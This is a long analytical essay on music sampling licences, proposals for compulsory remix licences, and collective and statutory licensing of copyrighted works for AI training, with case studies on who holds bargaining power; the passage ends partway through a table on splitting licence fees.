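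Sometimes the collective can't tell whom to pay. A distributor may upload a track with the performer's name but not the writers' names, or one of four co-writers may never have registered a share. When the collective started work, streaming services gave it about $424 million in royalties from earlier years that they had not matched to owners. The law lets the collective eventually divide unclaimed money among known owners by market share, so royalties that an obscure songwriter earned can end up with the largest publishers.

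### Why neither licence covers a sample

Recordings have a compulsory licence too, but only for internet and satellite radio, where listeners can't pick the song. None of these licences lets a musician put part of an old record into a new one.

| Licence | What it permits | Why it doesn't cover a sample |
|---|---|---|
| ASCAP or BMI blanket licence | Playing songs in public | It doesn't permit copying, and it covers only compositions |
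| Compulsory licence for songs | Recording a new version of a song, or selling and streaming copies | It doesn't permit copying an old recording, and a new version may not change the song's "basic melody or fundamental character" |
| Compulsory licence for internet radio | Playing recordings to listeners | It doesn't permit copying them into a new recording |

Biz Markie could have recorded a cover of "Alone Again (Naturally)" without asking Gilbert O'Sullivan. Instead, he looped eight bars of O'Sullivan's recording under new words, which copied the recording and turned the composition into a different song. Replaying the eight bars in the studio would have avoided copying the recording, but he would still have needed permission to change the composition.

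Justice White explained in a footnote why owners still license some music rights one at a time. A disc jockey needs permission immediately, but someone making a record or a film chooses the music well in advance and has time to negotiate. Kim says film and television producers still license each song individually. White's reasoning fits a producer who wants one loop much better than one who is making a dense collage of samples.

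### Proposals for a sampling licence

In 2016 Menell proposed a compulsory licence for remixes, mainly with mashups like Girl Talk's in mind. The artist would send the Copyright Office a fee, a copy of the track and a list of how long each sample plays. The Office would issue a digital certificate that streaming services and shops would use to divide the income.

Menell suggests, as one option, splitting the income equally among the owners of the compositions, the owners of the recordings and the remixer. Each song's share would depend on how many seconds of it the remixer uses. Suppose a mashup earns $9,000 and contains 60 seconds of one song and 30 of another. The first song's publisher and label would get $2,000 each, the second song's would get $1,000 each, and the remixer would keep $3,000. This would end royalty stacking, because the owners together could never claim more than two thirds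 of the income, however many samples the remixer added.

A sample's length is a crude measure of its value, though. Menell acknowledges that a very short sound can be famous, and that remixers might distort the split by adding long samples too quiet to hear. An equal three-way split also makes little sense for a rapper who adds one horn stab to an otherwise new song. Menell therefore considers limiting the licence to tracks with many samples, which would leave most sampled hits in the existing market.

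Sabbagh focuses on how to run a compulsory licence. His plan uses the public song database that the 2018 law created, blockchain (a shared electronic ledger) and smart contracts (programs that make payments automatically). These tools could make it much cheaper to find and pay owners, but they don't help decide what a sample is worth.

Willey doubts that officials could set fair prices. They would have to weigh the same factors as owners do when negotiating, such as fame and recognisability, and experts could reasonably disagree about these. No agency could afford to price every possible sample in advance, and a musician who had to wait until after release for a price might get an unexpectedly large bill.

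Willey proposes letting musicians use up to seven seconds of any recording for free and repeat them as often as they like. He chose seven seconds partly because of research on human attention and partly because that covers two bars of most songs. McLeod and DiCola had suggested a much lower limit of about one second or one percent of the work.

Willey's rule would have allowed the two-second guitar sample in *Bridgeport* and the six seconds of flute in *Newton*, but not Markie's eight bars. It's easy to apply, and it avoids the pricing problem by setting the price at zero. But it would take away the fees owners now earn from short, famous samples, and Willey expects most owners to oppose it. A record that relied on the rule could still infringe copyright abroad.

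### The 2016 white paper

The U.S. Department of Commerce (2016) considered a remix licence in its *White Paper on Remixes, First Sale, and Statutory Damages*. After public meetings and two rounds of written comments, it concluded that the evidence didn't establish a need to change the law, although it called remixes valuable.

The 1709 Blog's *Changes Ahead in U.S. Copyright Statutory Damages Law* (2016) sets out the Department of Commerce's main reasons for rejecting a compulsory remix licence. Congress had created the compulsory licence for songs because of a threatened monopoly in piano rolls, and the department saw no similar monopoly in remixes. Unlike existing compulsory licences, a remix licence would let people alter the work. The department also wanted owners to be able to refuse uses they found offensive, and mentioned an antisemitic version of "Hey Jude". Musonomics' *No Compulsory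 Licensing for Remixes, Determines DoC Internet Task Force* adds that the department thought a music licence would be too narrow, because it would exclude visual art, online video and recordings made before 1972.

The argument about monopoly is weak. Samplers face many owners who each have a veto, and separate owners of rights in the same track can charge more in total than a monopolist would. Nova Southeastern University's *The Good, the Bad and the Strange* reports that the white paper recorded a professor's warning that royalty demands could exceed 100 percent of a remixer's revenue. The objection about older recordings is also weaker now, because Congress brought them largely under federal law in 2018.

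The argument about offensive uses is better, but The 1709 Blog points out that fair use might already prevent the owner from blocking a hateful remix.

The department recommended more voluntary licensing, better education about fair use, and guidelines that owners and remixers would negotiate, rather than a new licence. NTIA's *The Need for Fair Use Guidelines for Remixes* (2016) says those guidelines would not be binding. They might help an amateur decide whether to post a video, but a label would still risk being sued.

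### Why the proposals failed

Some artists sincerely want to control who samples them. Aerosmith's singer, Steven Tyler, and the lawyer Dina LaPolt told the department that artists have a right to approve mashups. Songwriters lost the right to approve covers in 1909, but a cover leaves the song recognisably theirs, whereas a sampler can put a singer's voice behind words the singer hates. But DMG's experience suggests that outright refusals are fairly rare. Most owners probably value the power to refuse because it lets them set the price.

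The cover licence costs the same for a Beatles hit as for an obscure song, even though songs, like samples, differ greatly in value. The hit earns more because more people record it and buy the recordings. A single price for samples could work the same way, but the owners of famous recordings would lose a lot of money because they can now charge far more than other owners. Persuading them to accept a single price would therefore be harder than choosing one.

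Split ownership makes any scheme harder to agree on, because labels and publishers would have to settle how to divide the money. But split ownership doesn't explain the failure by itself, since Universal, Sony and Warner each own both record labels and publishing companies. Congress can also include recordings in a collective system, as it did with the internet radio licence.

Samplers also had very little political influence. The music publishers' trade association, NMPA (2016), welcomed the white paper and said openly that it had worked "extensively" with the patent office, which helped write the paper, to prevent new compulsory licences for remixes. The biggest buyers of sample licences are record labels, which also sell them. Even free speech groups, who might have spoken for samplers, mostly argued that mashups were already fair use. Menell found that almost everyone who commented advised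 the government not to intervene.

This lack of support best explains why Congress did nothing, but it doesn't explain why owners never set up a voluntary society for samples, as composers did for performances.

### When collective licensing of music has formed

Composers founded ASCAP because a single performance was worth less than the cost of negotiating for it. A sample often sells for thousands of dollars, so its owner can negotiate each sale and still make money. Owners who negotiate individually lose possible sales to musicians with very little money, but a blanket licence cheap enough for those musicians could also reduce what successful artists pay.

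ASCAP's founders also had a clear legal right to charge for performances. Kim doubts that the music industry can agree on a standard licence for AI training until courts decide which uses need permission. Unsettled law can't be the main obstacle to such a licence for sampling, because labels have routinely paid for recognisable loops since the early 1990s.

Radio was a good customer for a collecting society in other ways. Stations had steady revenue, kept logs of what they played, and broadcast songs without changing them. They were organised enough to create BMI when ASCAP asked for more than they would pay. Samplers are scattered, many have no money until a record sells, and each uses a song differently. A society could still track sales of their records, but its members would have to agree on how much of each record's success came from the sample.

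Owners may abandon collective licensing once they no longer need it. Priest reported in 2021 that Spotify, Apple and Amazon controlled two thirds of the world's streaming market and that streaming services log every play automatically. A large publisher can therefore find these customers and count what they use without a collecting society. The major publishers wanted to withdraw their streaming rights from ASCAP and BMI and negotiate higher fees themselves, but the consent decrees prevented them from withdrawing only those rights. Record labels were free to license Spotify and Apple directly, and Priest describes those deals as by far the most lucrative licences in the music business.

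## Collective and statutory licences for AI training

A single book adds so little to a language model that negotiating for it can cost more than the book is worth to the developer. Composers had a similar problem with public performances and founded ASCAP to solve it. Authors' societies have begun to offer collective licences for AI, and lawmakers in several countries have considered going further. But many of the new licences are for companies whose staff use AI tools, not for developers who train large models.

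### The licences on offer

In July 2024 the Copyright Clearance Center (CCC), which licenses American businesses to copy and share articles, added AI to its annual licence. A company that buys the licence can use the articles in its internal AI systems. A developer training a public chatbot needs a different licence, which CCC announced in March 2025. Huss-Ekerhult and Baris (2025), who work for the international federation of collective licensing societies, describe both licences in *Pro-Copyright, Pro-AI*, along with workplace licences in Germany, Japan and Australia.

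Britain's Copyright Licensing Agency (CLA) also licensed workplace use of AI first. Since early 2025, its licences have let corporate and public sector customers paste published material into ChatGPT, Copilot or Gemini. CLA designed a separate training licence, which covers training, fine-tuning and retrieval, mainly for copyright owners who can't negotiate their own deals. *Collective Management* (Gervais and Finlay, 2026), a paper on CCC's website, reports that CLA has launched this licence but names no developer that has bought it.

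GEMA, the German society for songwriters and music publishers, proposed a licence for music generators in September 2024. An AI company would pay 30 percent of its net income from generating music, and GEMA's members would also share in the income from later streams and broadcasts of that music. GEMA then sued OpenAI and Suno, neither of which had a GEMA licence.

Sweden's STIM launched its own music licence in September 2025. Its first customer was Songfox, a Stockholm start-up. STIM charges fees and a share of revenue, and requires customers to use software that estimates which songs influenced each output. STIM and GEMA license compositions, not recordings.

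Really Simple Licensing (RSL) is a technical standard that lets a website's owner post machine-readable terms for crawlers, the programs that collect web pages. The terms might include a fee for each page copied, or for each time a model uses the page in an answer. Owners can also join the RSL Collective, a non-profit that negotiates on behalf of its members. Reddit and Yahoo backed the standard when it launched in September 2025. However, developers can ignore the posted prices, and according to the online article *AI Trains on Your Art*, no major AI company had agreed to honour RSL.

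| Licence | Who joins | What it permits | How the fee is set |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCC | Publishers and authors who choose to | AI use inside the buyer's company; separate licence for public models | Annual fee; owners can sometimes price their own works |
| CLA | Authors and publishers, through their societies | Workplace use; separate licence for training | CLA sets terms, which a tribunal can review |
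| GEMA | Songwriters and music publishers | Training a music generator on compositions | 30 percent of net income, plus a share of later income |
| STIM | Songwriters and music publishers | Training a music generator on compositions | Fees plus a share of revenue |
| RSL | Any website owner | Whatever the owner's terms allow | The owner posts a price, or the collective negotiates |

Collective licensing for training "remains rare in the EU", according to answers to a 2025 EU questionnaire reported in Wolters Kluwer's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training* (2026). Many authors seem willing to join. Britain's Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society surveyed more than 13,500 of its members, and 81 percent said they would support a collective licence if the society could secure one. But small creators often don't know about such schemes or have no time to join them. This leaves gaps in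 the catalogue, so a developer who buys the licence can still be sued by those whose work is missing.

Large owners may also stay out of collective licensing. Stratton, a former lawyer for the American publishers' trade association, writes in *Market-Based Licensing for Publishers' Works Is Feasible. Big Tech Agrees* (2025) that most publishing houses prefer to license directly. If the owners of the most valuable catalogues make their own deals, a collecting society is left to license the works that developers want least.

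### Europe's opt-out rule

Copyright owners can opt out of the EU's exception for text and data mining. The EU's AI Act is meant to make developers respect those opt-outs even when they train their models outside the EU, according to *Removing Copyright Obstacles to AI Training While Ensuring Author Remuneration*.

In practice the opt-out works badly. It has no standard format, and courts in Germany, the Netherlands and Hungary have disagreed about what counts as a valid one. Many sites use robots.txt, a file that lists which pages crawlers should not visit, but studies suggest that many crawlers ignore it. A site that blocks crawlers too broadly may also disappear from search results. Even an opt-out that works brings in no money, because the owner can only keep the work out of training or let it be used for free.

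Few copyright owners opt in to or out of AI training. *The economics of copyright and AI* (Peukert, 2025), a study for the European Parliament, uses figures from LAION, a huge public dataset of images and captions from the web. About 2% of owners had opted out, and 0.07% had opted in. The default that lawmakers choose will therefore determine what happens to most works.

On 10 March 2026 the European Parliament adopted a resolution asking the European Commission to help each creative sector negotiate voluntary collective licences and to have the EU's intellectual property office manage opt-outs. Parliament also wanted developers to be required to disclose fully what they trained on. If they didn't, courts would presume that they had infringed copyright unless they could prove otherwise.

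The presumption could do more for licensing than the rest of the resolution. An owner who suspects a developer of using its work must now find evidence in the developer's files, as Sony is trying to do with Udio. Under the presumption, a developer that kept its files secret would probably lose, so buying a licence would be more attractive. But the resolution doesn't bind the Commission, which decides whether to propose new EU laws. The Commission was due to review the copyright directive no earlier than June 2026.

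### Extending a licence to owners who never joined

An extended collective licence would cover some works that a voluntary one misses, because it also applies to owners who haven't joined the society. Huss-Ekerhult and Baris explain that the society must pay non-members on the same basis as members and tell its customers who has opted out. The Nordic countries developed the system, and the Czech Republic, Hungary, Romania and Slovenia have since adopted versions of it.

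A society can issue an extended licence only if it represents a substantial number of owners, which limits the licence's use for AI training. A Nordic writers' society could plausibly meet this requirement for novels. But no society represents a substantial share of the people who post on forums or review hotels, so a developer that wants the whole web could not get an extended licence for their writing.

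Authors may also resent a collecting society that licenses their work without asking. Spain's culture ministry proposed an extended collective licence for AI training in November 2024 and withdrew it two months later, after artists' groups objected.

### Taking away the right to refuse

Under a statutory licence, the law would permit training on everyone's works at a price that officials set. A committee of India's commerce ministry proposed something close to this in December 2025. Developers could train on any work they had obtained lawfully, and owners couldn't refuse. Developers would pay a share of their revenue, at a rate set by a government-appointed committee, but only once they earned money from the model. A single body would collect the payments and pass them on through collecting societies. Nasscom, which represents India's technology companies, dissented.

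A licence of this kind might conflict with the Berne Convention, the main copyright treaty. A country may make an exception to the owner's right to control copying only if the exception passes three tests. It must cover "certain special cases", must not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work, and must not unreasonably harm the owner's legitimate interests. Wolters Kluwer's article applies the tests in turn:

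1. A licence to copy nearly every work in existence hardly looks like a special case. On the other hand, many countries let people copy music for private use, which also affects a vast number of works, and those rules have survived. A precisely defined purpose might be enough.
2. Training alone probably doesn't interfere with normal sales, because any one work earns so little from it. Output that competes with the work might.
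3. Fair payment may prevent unreasonable harm. But an author would lose the power to keep a work out of a model they found objectionable, and money may not make up for that.

The second test would be easier to meet if the licence permitted only the copying done for training. But a developer would then still be liable if its model reproduced a memorised song, as OpenAI was in Munich. A licence that also covered output would be more useful to developers but harder to reconcile with the treaty.

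American officials have shown little interest in a compulsory licence. In its 2025 report on AI training, the U.S. Copyright Office recommended letting the licensing market develop without government intervention. It suggested considering extended collective licences only if the market failed for particular kinds of works.

The Justice Department went further in the developers' favour on 1 September 2026, when it filed a statement in the lawsuits against OpenAI that described training as extraordinarily transformative and warned that limits on training material could slow science and weaken the economy. *Does Copyright Law Lose to National Security* (2026) points out that developers had already made similar arguments. The filing doesn't bind the court, but if the judge agrees with it, developers will have much less reason to buy a collective licence for training in the United States.

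### Could licences cover enough text?

In *Generative AI*, a keynote on copyright politics, Samuelson (2025) considered collective licensing as a possible compromise between owners and developers. Sag doubts that it could work for large language models, and calculates that *The New York Times* would need about 316,000 years to write as much text as Meta used to train Llama 3. Large owners are worth negotiating with but have too little text, and nobody manages most of the works of the small owners, who together have plenty.

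Stratton replies that developers are confusing licensing professional work, which is practical, with licensing every comment on the internet, which may not be. Books3, a pirated dataset that developers used for training, held about 190,000 books, and a licence from one large publisher could cover more than 100,000. The American publishers' association has only about 110 members. Dow Jones, which publishes *The Wall Street Journal*, has made AI agreements with nearly 4,000 news publishers.

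These figures show that a developer could sign enough contracts, but publishers don't always hold the training rights. HarperCollins had to ask each of its authors before licensing their books. A developer that wanted 100,000 titles from one publisher might have to wait for tens of thousands of authors to answer.

Stratton's figures for news also support Sag's argument. Licences from 15 news groups would cover 10 to 13 percent of the web addresses in three datasets of the kind used to train early language models. That is a lot for 15 contracts, but it leaves nearly nine tenths of the addresses unlicensed. OpenAI built the original dataset from pages that Reddit users had recommended, so news probably makes up a larger share of it than of the web as a whole.

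Sag and Stratton disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Stratton leaves amateur writing out of his argument, and Sag accepts that large owners can sell their archives. They disagree about whether the law should require a licence for professional work when developers can't get one for everything else. The law could do so if courts treated professional work differently from other text. A developer could then license books and news while relying on fair use for forum posts.

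### Owners nobody can find

Voluntary licences can't cover works whose owners are unknown. Peukert cites estimates that such works make up about 13 percent of in-copyright books in the EU and as much as 95 percent of some early twentieth-century newspapers. Searching for the owners can cost 20 to 50 times as much as scanning the works.

An extended licence could cover the missing owners if a society represented enough similar owners. A statutory licence could cover all of them because it wouldn't need anyone's consent. Gervais and Finlay defend only voluntary licences and leave the other two outside their paper's scope, so they don't solve the problem of missing owners.

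Even when copyright owners are known, they may not have authorised a collecting society to license their works for AI training. A society set up to license photocopying can't assume that its members also agreed to training. Sag questions whether CCC has the necessary authority from the owners it claims to represent, and Gervais and Finlay accept that societies will probably need clearer mandates for AI.

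### Counting what a model used

Radio stations can tell ASCAP which songs they played. Sag argues that no comparable record exists for AI, because nobody can reliably trace an answer to the works that shaped it. In his view, a collecting society for language models would work more like a tax than a licence, and would pay hardly anyone except large copyright owners who already have deals.

This objection combines two measurements, which files a developer copied for training and how much each file influenced the model. The developer can list the files even if no one can measure their influence. A society could use that list to decide who is owed something, but not to determine how much each work contributed. STIM's software is meant to estimate that contribution, but its estimates may be wrong even if they look precise, and retraining the model to check them is usually too expensive.

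Photocopying may be a better comparison than radio. Huss-Ekerhult and Baris describe societies that charge a fee per student or employee, and countries that add a levy to the price of copying machines. These systems have operated for decades without exact records of what was copied. Their payments are only roughly fair, but Sag's objection would apply to them too.

Photocopying societies had a fairly clear group of people to pay, because schools mostly copied textbooks, articles and sheet music by professional authors. A training corpus also includes vast amounts of casual writing, and a society can't send a few cents to everyone who ever posted a comment. Rough payment is therefore workable for books and journals, where Stratton's argument for licensing is also strongest.

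### Training in one country and selling in another

Gervais and Finlay's best argument for collective licensing is that it can work across borders. A court ruling applies in one country, so developers could face conflicting rules for years. Collecting societies already have agreements with one another that let each license foreign works, and they could use these to sell a single licence covering many countries. A developer that bought one wouldn't have to wait for dozens of lawsuits to finish.

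But a developer can choose where to train, which mattered in Getty's case against Stability. If American courts accept fair use as a defence for training, a developer can train in the United States and decide country by country whether it needs permission to offer the finished model.

A statutory licence is more limited because it applies only in the country that enacts it. An Indian licence, for example, can't protect a developer from a German lawsuit over song lyrics. Unless many countries adopted compatible laws, a developer might have to pay several governments for access to much the same books.

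### Who would pay how much?

Stratton argues that large developers can afford to pay. In October 2024 investors valued OpenAI at $157 billion, and Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent company and Meta were worth far more. Licensing wouldn't bankrupt them, but even a rich buyer has no reason to pay more for a book than the value the book adds to its model.

Stratton also quotes Meta's statement that training data is "highly substitutable", to show that a developer would lose little if it failed to reach agreement with a few owners. This substitutability also weakens any owner who bargains alone. A collecting society could ask for more, but if it grew powerful enough to succeed, a court might need to limit its prices, as one does for ASCAP.

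Huss-Ekerhult and Baris don't say what a developer would pay under the licences they describe. GEMA asks for 30 percent of net income, about twice the share of revenue that American streaming services pay for compositions, although the two shares are calculated slightly differently. Record labels would also want to be paid, and if they asked for 50 percent, the developer of a music generator would have 20 percent left for computing, staff and all other expenses. Collective licensing reduces the number of negotiations, but the combined royalties can still be high if each society sets its price separately.

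### The European Parliament's economic study

Peukert compares four policies: a free exception for all training, an exception with an opt-out, a licensing market in which owners must opt in, and a statutory licence. He argues that paying for works that already exist can't produce more of them, so payments are useful to society only if they encourage new works that keep AI up to date.

In his model, the value of AI to its users depends on how many works developers can train on, how representative those works are, and whether people keep producing new ones:

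A = σ^γ × D × μ^m

A is the most that any user would pay for AI. D is the number of existing works, and σ is the share of them that developers may use. μ is the supply of new works divided by the supply needed to keep the collection up to date. It is capped at 1, so new works beyond the needed supply add nothing. The exponents γ and m control how much missing works and stale works matter, respectively.

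Peukert sets γ at 2.88, so losing 2 percent of works lowers A by nearly 6 percent. He gets such a large effect because owners who opt out tend to hold particular kinds of work, such as stock photographs, which leaves the remaining works less representative. He sets m at 0.5, so A drops by about 11 percent if the supply of new works falls to 80 percent of what is needed.

He took the other main figures from several sources:

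- *What AI is worth to users.* Researchers offered Americans money to give up AI and estimated that users gained about $97 billion a year beyond what they paid.
- *How creators respond.* Uploads to the photo site Unsplash fell by about 21 percent among affected users after it released pictures for commercial AI research.
- *How quickly works go out of date.* He assumes that they lose 1.5 percent of their value each month, which halves it in just under four years.
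- *The cost of running a licence.* He found that 19 European collecting societies spent an average of about 10 percent of their income on administration.

The statutory licence performed best, with its royalty set just high enough to restore the supply of new works. The table gives the total annual benefit to users, AI companies and creators, minus the costs of administration and new works.

| Policy | Total benefit per year |
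|---|---|
| Statutory licence at the best rate | $98.8 billion |
| Licensing market with equal bargaining power | $84.6 billion |
| Free exception | $79.8 billion |
| Free exception with opt-out | $73.9 billion |
| Licensing market on the terms best for owners | $63.6 billion |

The EU's current rule is closest to the exception with opt-out, which is the worst of the realistic options because it makes fewer works available and does not fund new ones.

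Peukert's results suggest that the best royalty is large, although he calls it modest. Under the statutory licence, creators receive about $2.2 billion and AI companies keep about $2.3 billion, so the royalty takes roughly half of what users pay. The price of AI would about double by his formula, but hardly anyone in the model stops using it, because he assumes that most people value AI at far more than it costs. The royalty looks large partly because he puts American AI revenue at $2.25 billion, although he also cites an estimate of $7 billion.

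In the licensing market he compares it with, owners make $32.2 billion after the cost of new works, while AI companies keep $1.3 billion. Owners therefore take more than 95 percent of the companies' sales, far more than even GEMA's 30 percent. Under his participation formula, almost every owner joins at such a high royalty, so the market does badly in this calculation because AI becomes expensive, not because works are missing. With royalties closer to those in real deals, the result could be quite different.

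Peukert also assumes that nearly perfect competition keeps AI cheap, and thinks owners' bargaining power mostly harms users. In *Market Design for AI*, Farboodi and colleagues instead assume a single AI company that pays creators too little, so they want someone to bargain for all creators together. Both could be right about the markets they assume, so the choice between their policies depends on how much competition developers actually face, both for customers and for data.

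The evidence about new works is thin too. Four studies found that AI reduced contributions from human creators by similar amounts, but all four looked at stock-photo platforms. On Unsplash, photographers mostly share pictures for free, so if they stopped because they disliked AI, a small royalty might not bring them back. Peukert bases the cost of making a new work on an estimate of $1.64 for a song, which is hard to believe for a finished recording and is a poor guide to the cost of a novel or a newspaper investigation.

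The effect on news is also uncertain. Fagan (2026) warns that AI summaries have sharply reduced visits to the sites they draw on, while Peukert cites an early study in which overall traffic to American news sites held steady after Google introduced its summaries. If publishers aren't losing readers, they need less compensation to keep reporting.

Peukert doesn't present his dollar figures as policy advice, and he published a tool that lets readers change the assumptions. The best royalty falls towards zero if administration is expensive or the AI market has little competition, and an exception that allows training without payment may then work as well as a statutory licence. Where a royalty is worthwhile, he advises officials to set it slightly too high, because a small excess costs users little and a royalty that is too low leaves too few new works.

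## Who gained bargaining power

Sampling gave the owners of thousands of half-forgotten recordings a second chance to sell them. The money goes first to whoever holds the copyrights in the composition and the recording, who are often neither the songwriter nor the performers. Training licences work similarly. The developer pays the owner, and a contract signed long before generative AI may determine whether the creator gets a share.

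### Bridgeport's 901-page complaint

Bridgeport Music, whose lawsuit led to the 2005 "get a license or do not sample" ruling, built its business on this kind of ownership. In 2006 Slate described it as a one-man company, owned by the former music producer Armen Boladian, with no employees and no reported assets except copyrights. Many of those copyrights were in songs by George Clinton, whose work with Parliament and Funkadelic rap producers favoured as a source of samples.

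In May 2001 Bridgeport and three related companies filed a single lawsuit in Nashville over samples of their music. According to Judge Campbell's opinion in *Bridgeport Music, Inc. v. 11C Music* (2001), the complaint ran to 901 pages, named more than 770 companies and contained 477 claims of copyright infringement. The defendants included labels, publishers, film studios, sample clearance firms and Burger King. Campbell wrote that he couldn't hold a hearing because his courtroom would seat only a small fraction of the defendants and their lawyers. He held that each song was a separate matter, and the court split the complaint into 476 cases.

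An owner who sues over a whole catalogue still has an advantage after such a split. Bridgeport expected the same expert testimony to help with many of its claims, and it could reuse its evidence of ownership when several records had sampled the same song. A small label with one disputed record had to pay for a defence from scratch. In a 2007 Sixth Circuit case involving 20 defendants, Bridgeport had conceded that its claims against them were weak, but only after the two sides "had expended significant time and money", as Judge Gilman put it.

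By late 2006, according to Slate, Bridgeport's lawsuits had led to many dismissals and settlements and two major victories. In one of those victories, over The Notorious B.I.G.'s *Ready to Die*, the jury awarded $3.5 million in punitive damages, which the appeals court cut to about a tenth of that amount, according to a commentary by Cronin. Slate's label for Bridgeport, "sample troll", is a little unfair, since copyright law lets owners enforce rights in works they didn't write. Slate's better complaint is that Bridgeport kept the money, so the lawsuits did little for the musicians whose work had made the samples valuable.

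### Clinton, his keyboard player and a stranger with a guitar

Clinton has argued for more than thirty years that Boladian took his songs dishonestly. *George Clinton Successfully Defeats Defamation Suit* (Cashmere, 2021) reports that a federal judge held in 1994 that Clinton had not signed the document Boladian's company used to register its rights. Boladian later sued Clinton for repeating the accusation in his autobiography. A Los Angeles jury unanimously rejected that claim, according to Ebony's *George Clinton wins defamation lawsuit against Armen Boladian*. However, a defendant can win a defamation case without proving that what he wrote was true.

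Neither decision gave Clinton his catalogue back. In March 2025 he sued again, alleging that Boladian had fraudulently obtained about 90 percent of it (Ross, *George Clinton sues former business partner in $100 million copyright lawsuit*, 2025). He also complains that Boladian's companies sued him for "sampling his own work" (quoted in Bradley, *Sam Lipshie Quoted in Law.com on George Clinton Lawsuit*, 2025). Boladian asked the court to dismiss the case and penalise Clinton for raising issues that other courts had already decided, according to Law360's *Clinton v. Boladian et al*.

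Clinton is also a defendant in a suit by the estate of Bernie Worrell, Parliament-Funkadelic's keyboard player and musical director. In 1976 Worrell signed a contract that would have transferred his rights in the recordings to Clinton's company in return for royalties, but the company never signed it. In May 2026 the Sixth Circuit let the estate go to trial over whether Worrell co-owned recordings from the three years after the contract, according to Music Business Worldwide's *George Clinton must face late bandmate's estate copyright suit, appeals court rules* (2026). The judges thought his playing and arranging were original enough to support the claim. If the estate wins, it could normally expect a share of what those recordings earn from licences, including sample licences.

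Few players have a claim as strong as Worrell's. Funkadelic's "Get Off Your Ass and Jam", the recording in the 2005 case, has a solo by a guitarist nobody seems able to name. Clinton says in Far Out's *The mystery guitarist behind one of Funkadelic's greatest solos* that they agreed on $25, but he paid $50 because he loved the result. He later looked for the man and couldn't find him. Guitarists were still guessing who he was in September 2026, according to *Maybe it was a guy on smack who got paid $50* (Weller and Daly, 2026). If he also played the opening riff, he earned $50 from the three notes that led to the strictest American court ruling on sampling.

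Producers have sampled Clyde Stubblefield's drumming for James Brown in more than 1,300 songs. His name is well known, but Sabbagh notes that he received next to nothing. Session players usually take a fee and leave the recording right to the label or bandleader, and they rarely get a songwriting credit for a drum pattern. A producer who wants the drums therefore has no legal reason to negotiate with the drummer. More licensing would not have helped Stubblefield unless his contract, or a later agreement, had given him a share.

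### What sampling did for older artists

The case that sampling helped the artists who were sampled is strongest for Clinton. Most of his records were out of print by the 1980s. Sampling introduced a new generation to his music, and labels reissued most of his work, according to research that Sabbagh quotes. Clinton told an interviewer that he was glad to hear rappers use his songs because "it was a way to get back on the radio". He benefited even while fighting over who should collect the fees.

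Corrado likewise argues that sampled artists have profited from both royalties and exposure. But the extra sales in the study of 450 hits described earlier were modest, and part of that money would have gone to a label. Exposure is worth more to performers who can turn it into concert bookings, and for that the audience has to know their names. A singer whose voice carries the new chorus can benefit a good deal, but an uncredited drummer or guitarist probably can't.

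### Who can afford to ask

On the buying side, the shift from free sampling to licensing favoured musicians with large labels. Danny Brown released his 2016 album *Atrocity Exhibition* on Warp, a successful independent label. He said about $70,000 of his $100,000 advance for the album went on samples, and that he was still in debt from it in 2023, according to The Fader's *How venture capital changed the business of sampling* (2023). The producer Pi'erre Bourne said in a video series that he stopped relying on samples early in his career because he couldn't pay to clear them.

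A major label can lend an artist more money and wait longer to recover it. It also deals with the same publishers and rival labels year after year, so its staff know whom to call, and those contacts expect to need favours in return. If a sister company owns the sampled recording, part of the fee stays within the group. Independent labels average only about forty artists each, according to figures Corrado cites, so they have fewer hits to pay for the expensive failures.

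These advantages matter most for famous or complicated samples. Cardi B's "Be Careful" credits twelve writers. It samples a Lauryn Hill song that samples the Wu-Tang Clan, who had sampled a recording of "The Way We Were". A label that expects a hit can afford to settle with all of the writers. Corrado also mentions an artist who normally refused to license samples but agreed for a six-figure sum. McLeod and DiCola concluded that commercial success had become a threshold for clearing samples, which disadvantages musicians who need the sample to make a successful record.

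### Investors who pitch samples

In the early 1990s, rights owners mostly waited for samplers to contact them or caught them afterwards, but some owners now make the first approach. Primary Wave, a company that buys music rights, began to grow quickly in 2016 after a $300 million investment from firms including BlackRock. It acquired part of the publishing rights in Rick Astley's "Never Gonna Give You Up" and pitched the idea of reusing the song to the rapper Yung Gravy's team. He had a hit with it in 2022. Another investor, Hipgnosis, bought the Rick James catalogue and offered producers the separate instrumental and vocal tracks. Nicki Minaj used James's "Super Freak" for "Super Freaky Girl", which went to number one. The Fader cites both cases as evidence that sampling has become a transaction between businesses.

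An investor who buys a song catalogue has more reason than a songwriter to approve samples. It paid a large sum for future income, has no artistic reputation to protect, and can send producers files with little effort. That should make samples from investors' catalogues easier to clear, though not necessarily cheaper. The songwriter who sold the catalogue gets nothing more from a later hit unless they kept a share under the contract. The sale price presumably included some of the expected income, but the investor keeps the gain if a song does better than either side expected.

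Astley's case also shows that a performer may have power that no catalogue buyer can acquire. Yung Gravy's team had licensed the composition and hired someone to imitate Astley's singing. The recording right doesn't cover imitation, but Astley sued over the use of his voice, and the two sides settled for an undisclosed sum. Singers may be able to bring the same kind of claim over AI models that imitate their voices, whatever their labels have agreed about the recordings, but drummers could not.

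### Whose signature does a developer need?

In the training deals with known terms, creators did better when the deal required their consent. HarperCollins, which needed its authors' permission, offered them half the fee. Reddit's users had already accepted terms that let the company reuse their posts. Jia and colleagues put the value of Reddit's data licences at $203 million by early 2024 and the users' share at nothing.

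Photographers who sell through the picture library Shutterstock fall in between. The company started selling sets of pictures for AI training in 2021, relying on a clause in its contributors' terms that allowed it to develop new products. It added an opt-out in January 2023. According to Shutterstock (2024), contributors receive an average of 20 percent of what it earns from these deals. The order of the three shares, from half to a fifth to nothing, is what one would expect if creators' shares depended on whether they could refuse. But three cases can't establish a rule, and the shares may also reflect effort, since a book takes far longer to write than a forum post.

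Labels have the most bargaining power in music because they can license a recording without asking everyone who played on it. The musicians' union that is suing Universal and Warner doesn't know which recordings the labels licensed to Udio and Suno. Songwriters usually have to check their publishing contracts to learn whether they could have refused. The payment terms are secret, so nobody outside the companies can say how much of the money has reached musicians or songwriters.

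### Four ways to split the same fee

Even an owner who wants to pay creators fairly has to choose a formula. Suppose a picture library receives $10,000 to share among three photographers. The first supplied 5,000 pictures of sunsets, the second 4,000 pictures of sunsets, and the third 1,000 pictures of surgery. Customers downloaded their pictures 700, 200 and 100 times, respectively.

Suppose also that the ability to generate pictures of sunsets accounts for 60 percent of the value the pictures add to the model, and that either sunset collection alone would have been enough to teach that ability. The surgical pictures account for the other 40 percent.

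| Rule | 5,000 sunsets | 4,000 sunsets | 1,000 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | $3,333 | $3,333 | $3,333 |
| Number of pictures | $5,000 | $4,000 | $1,000 |
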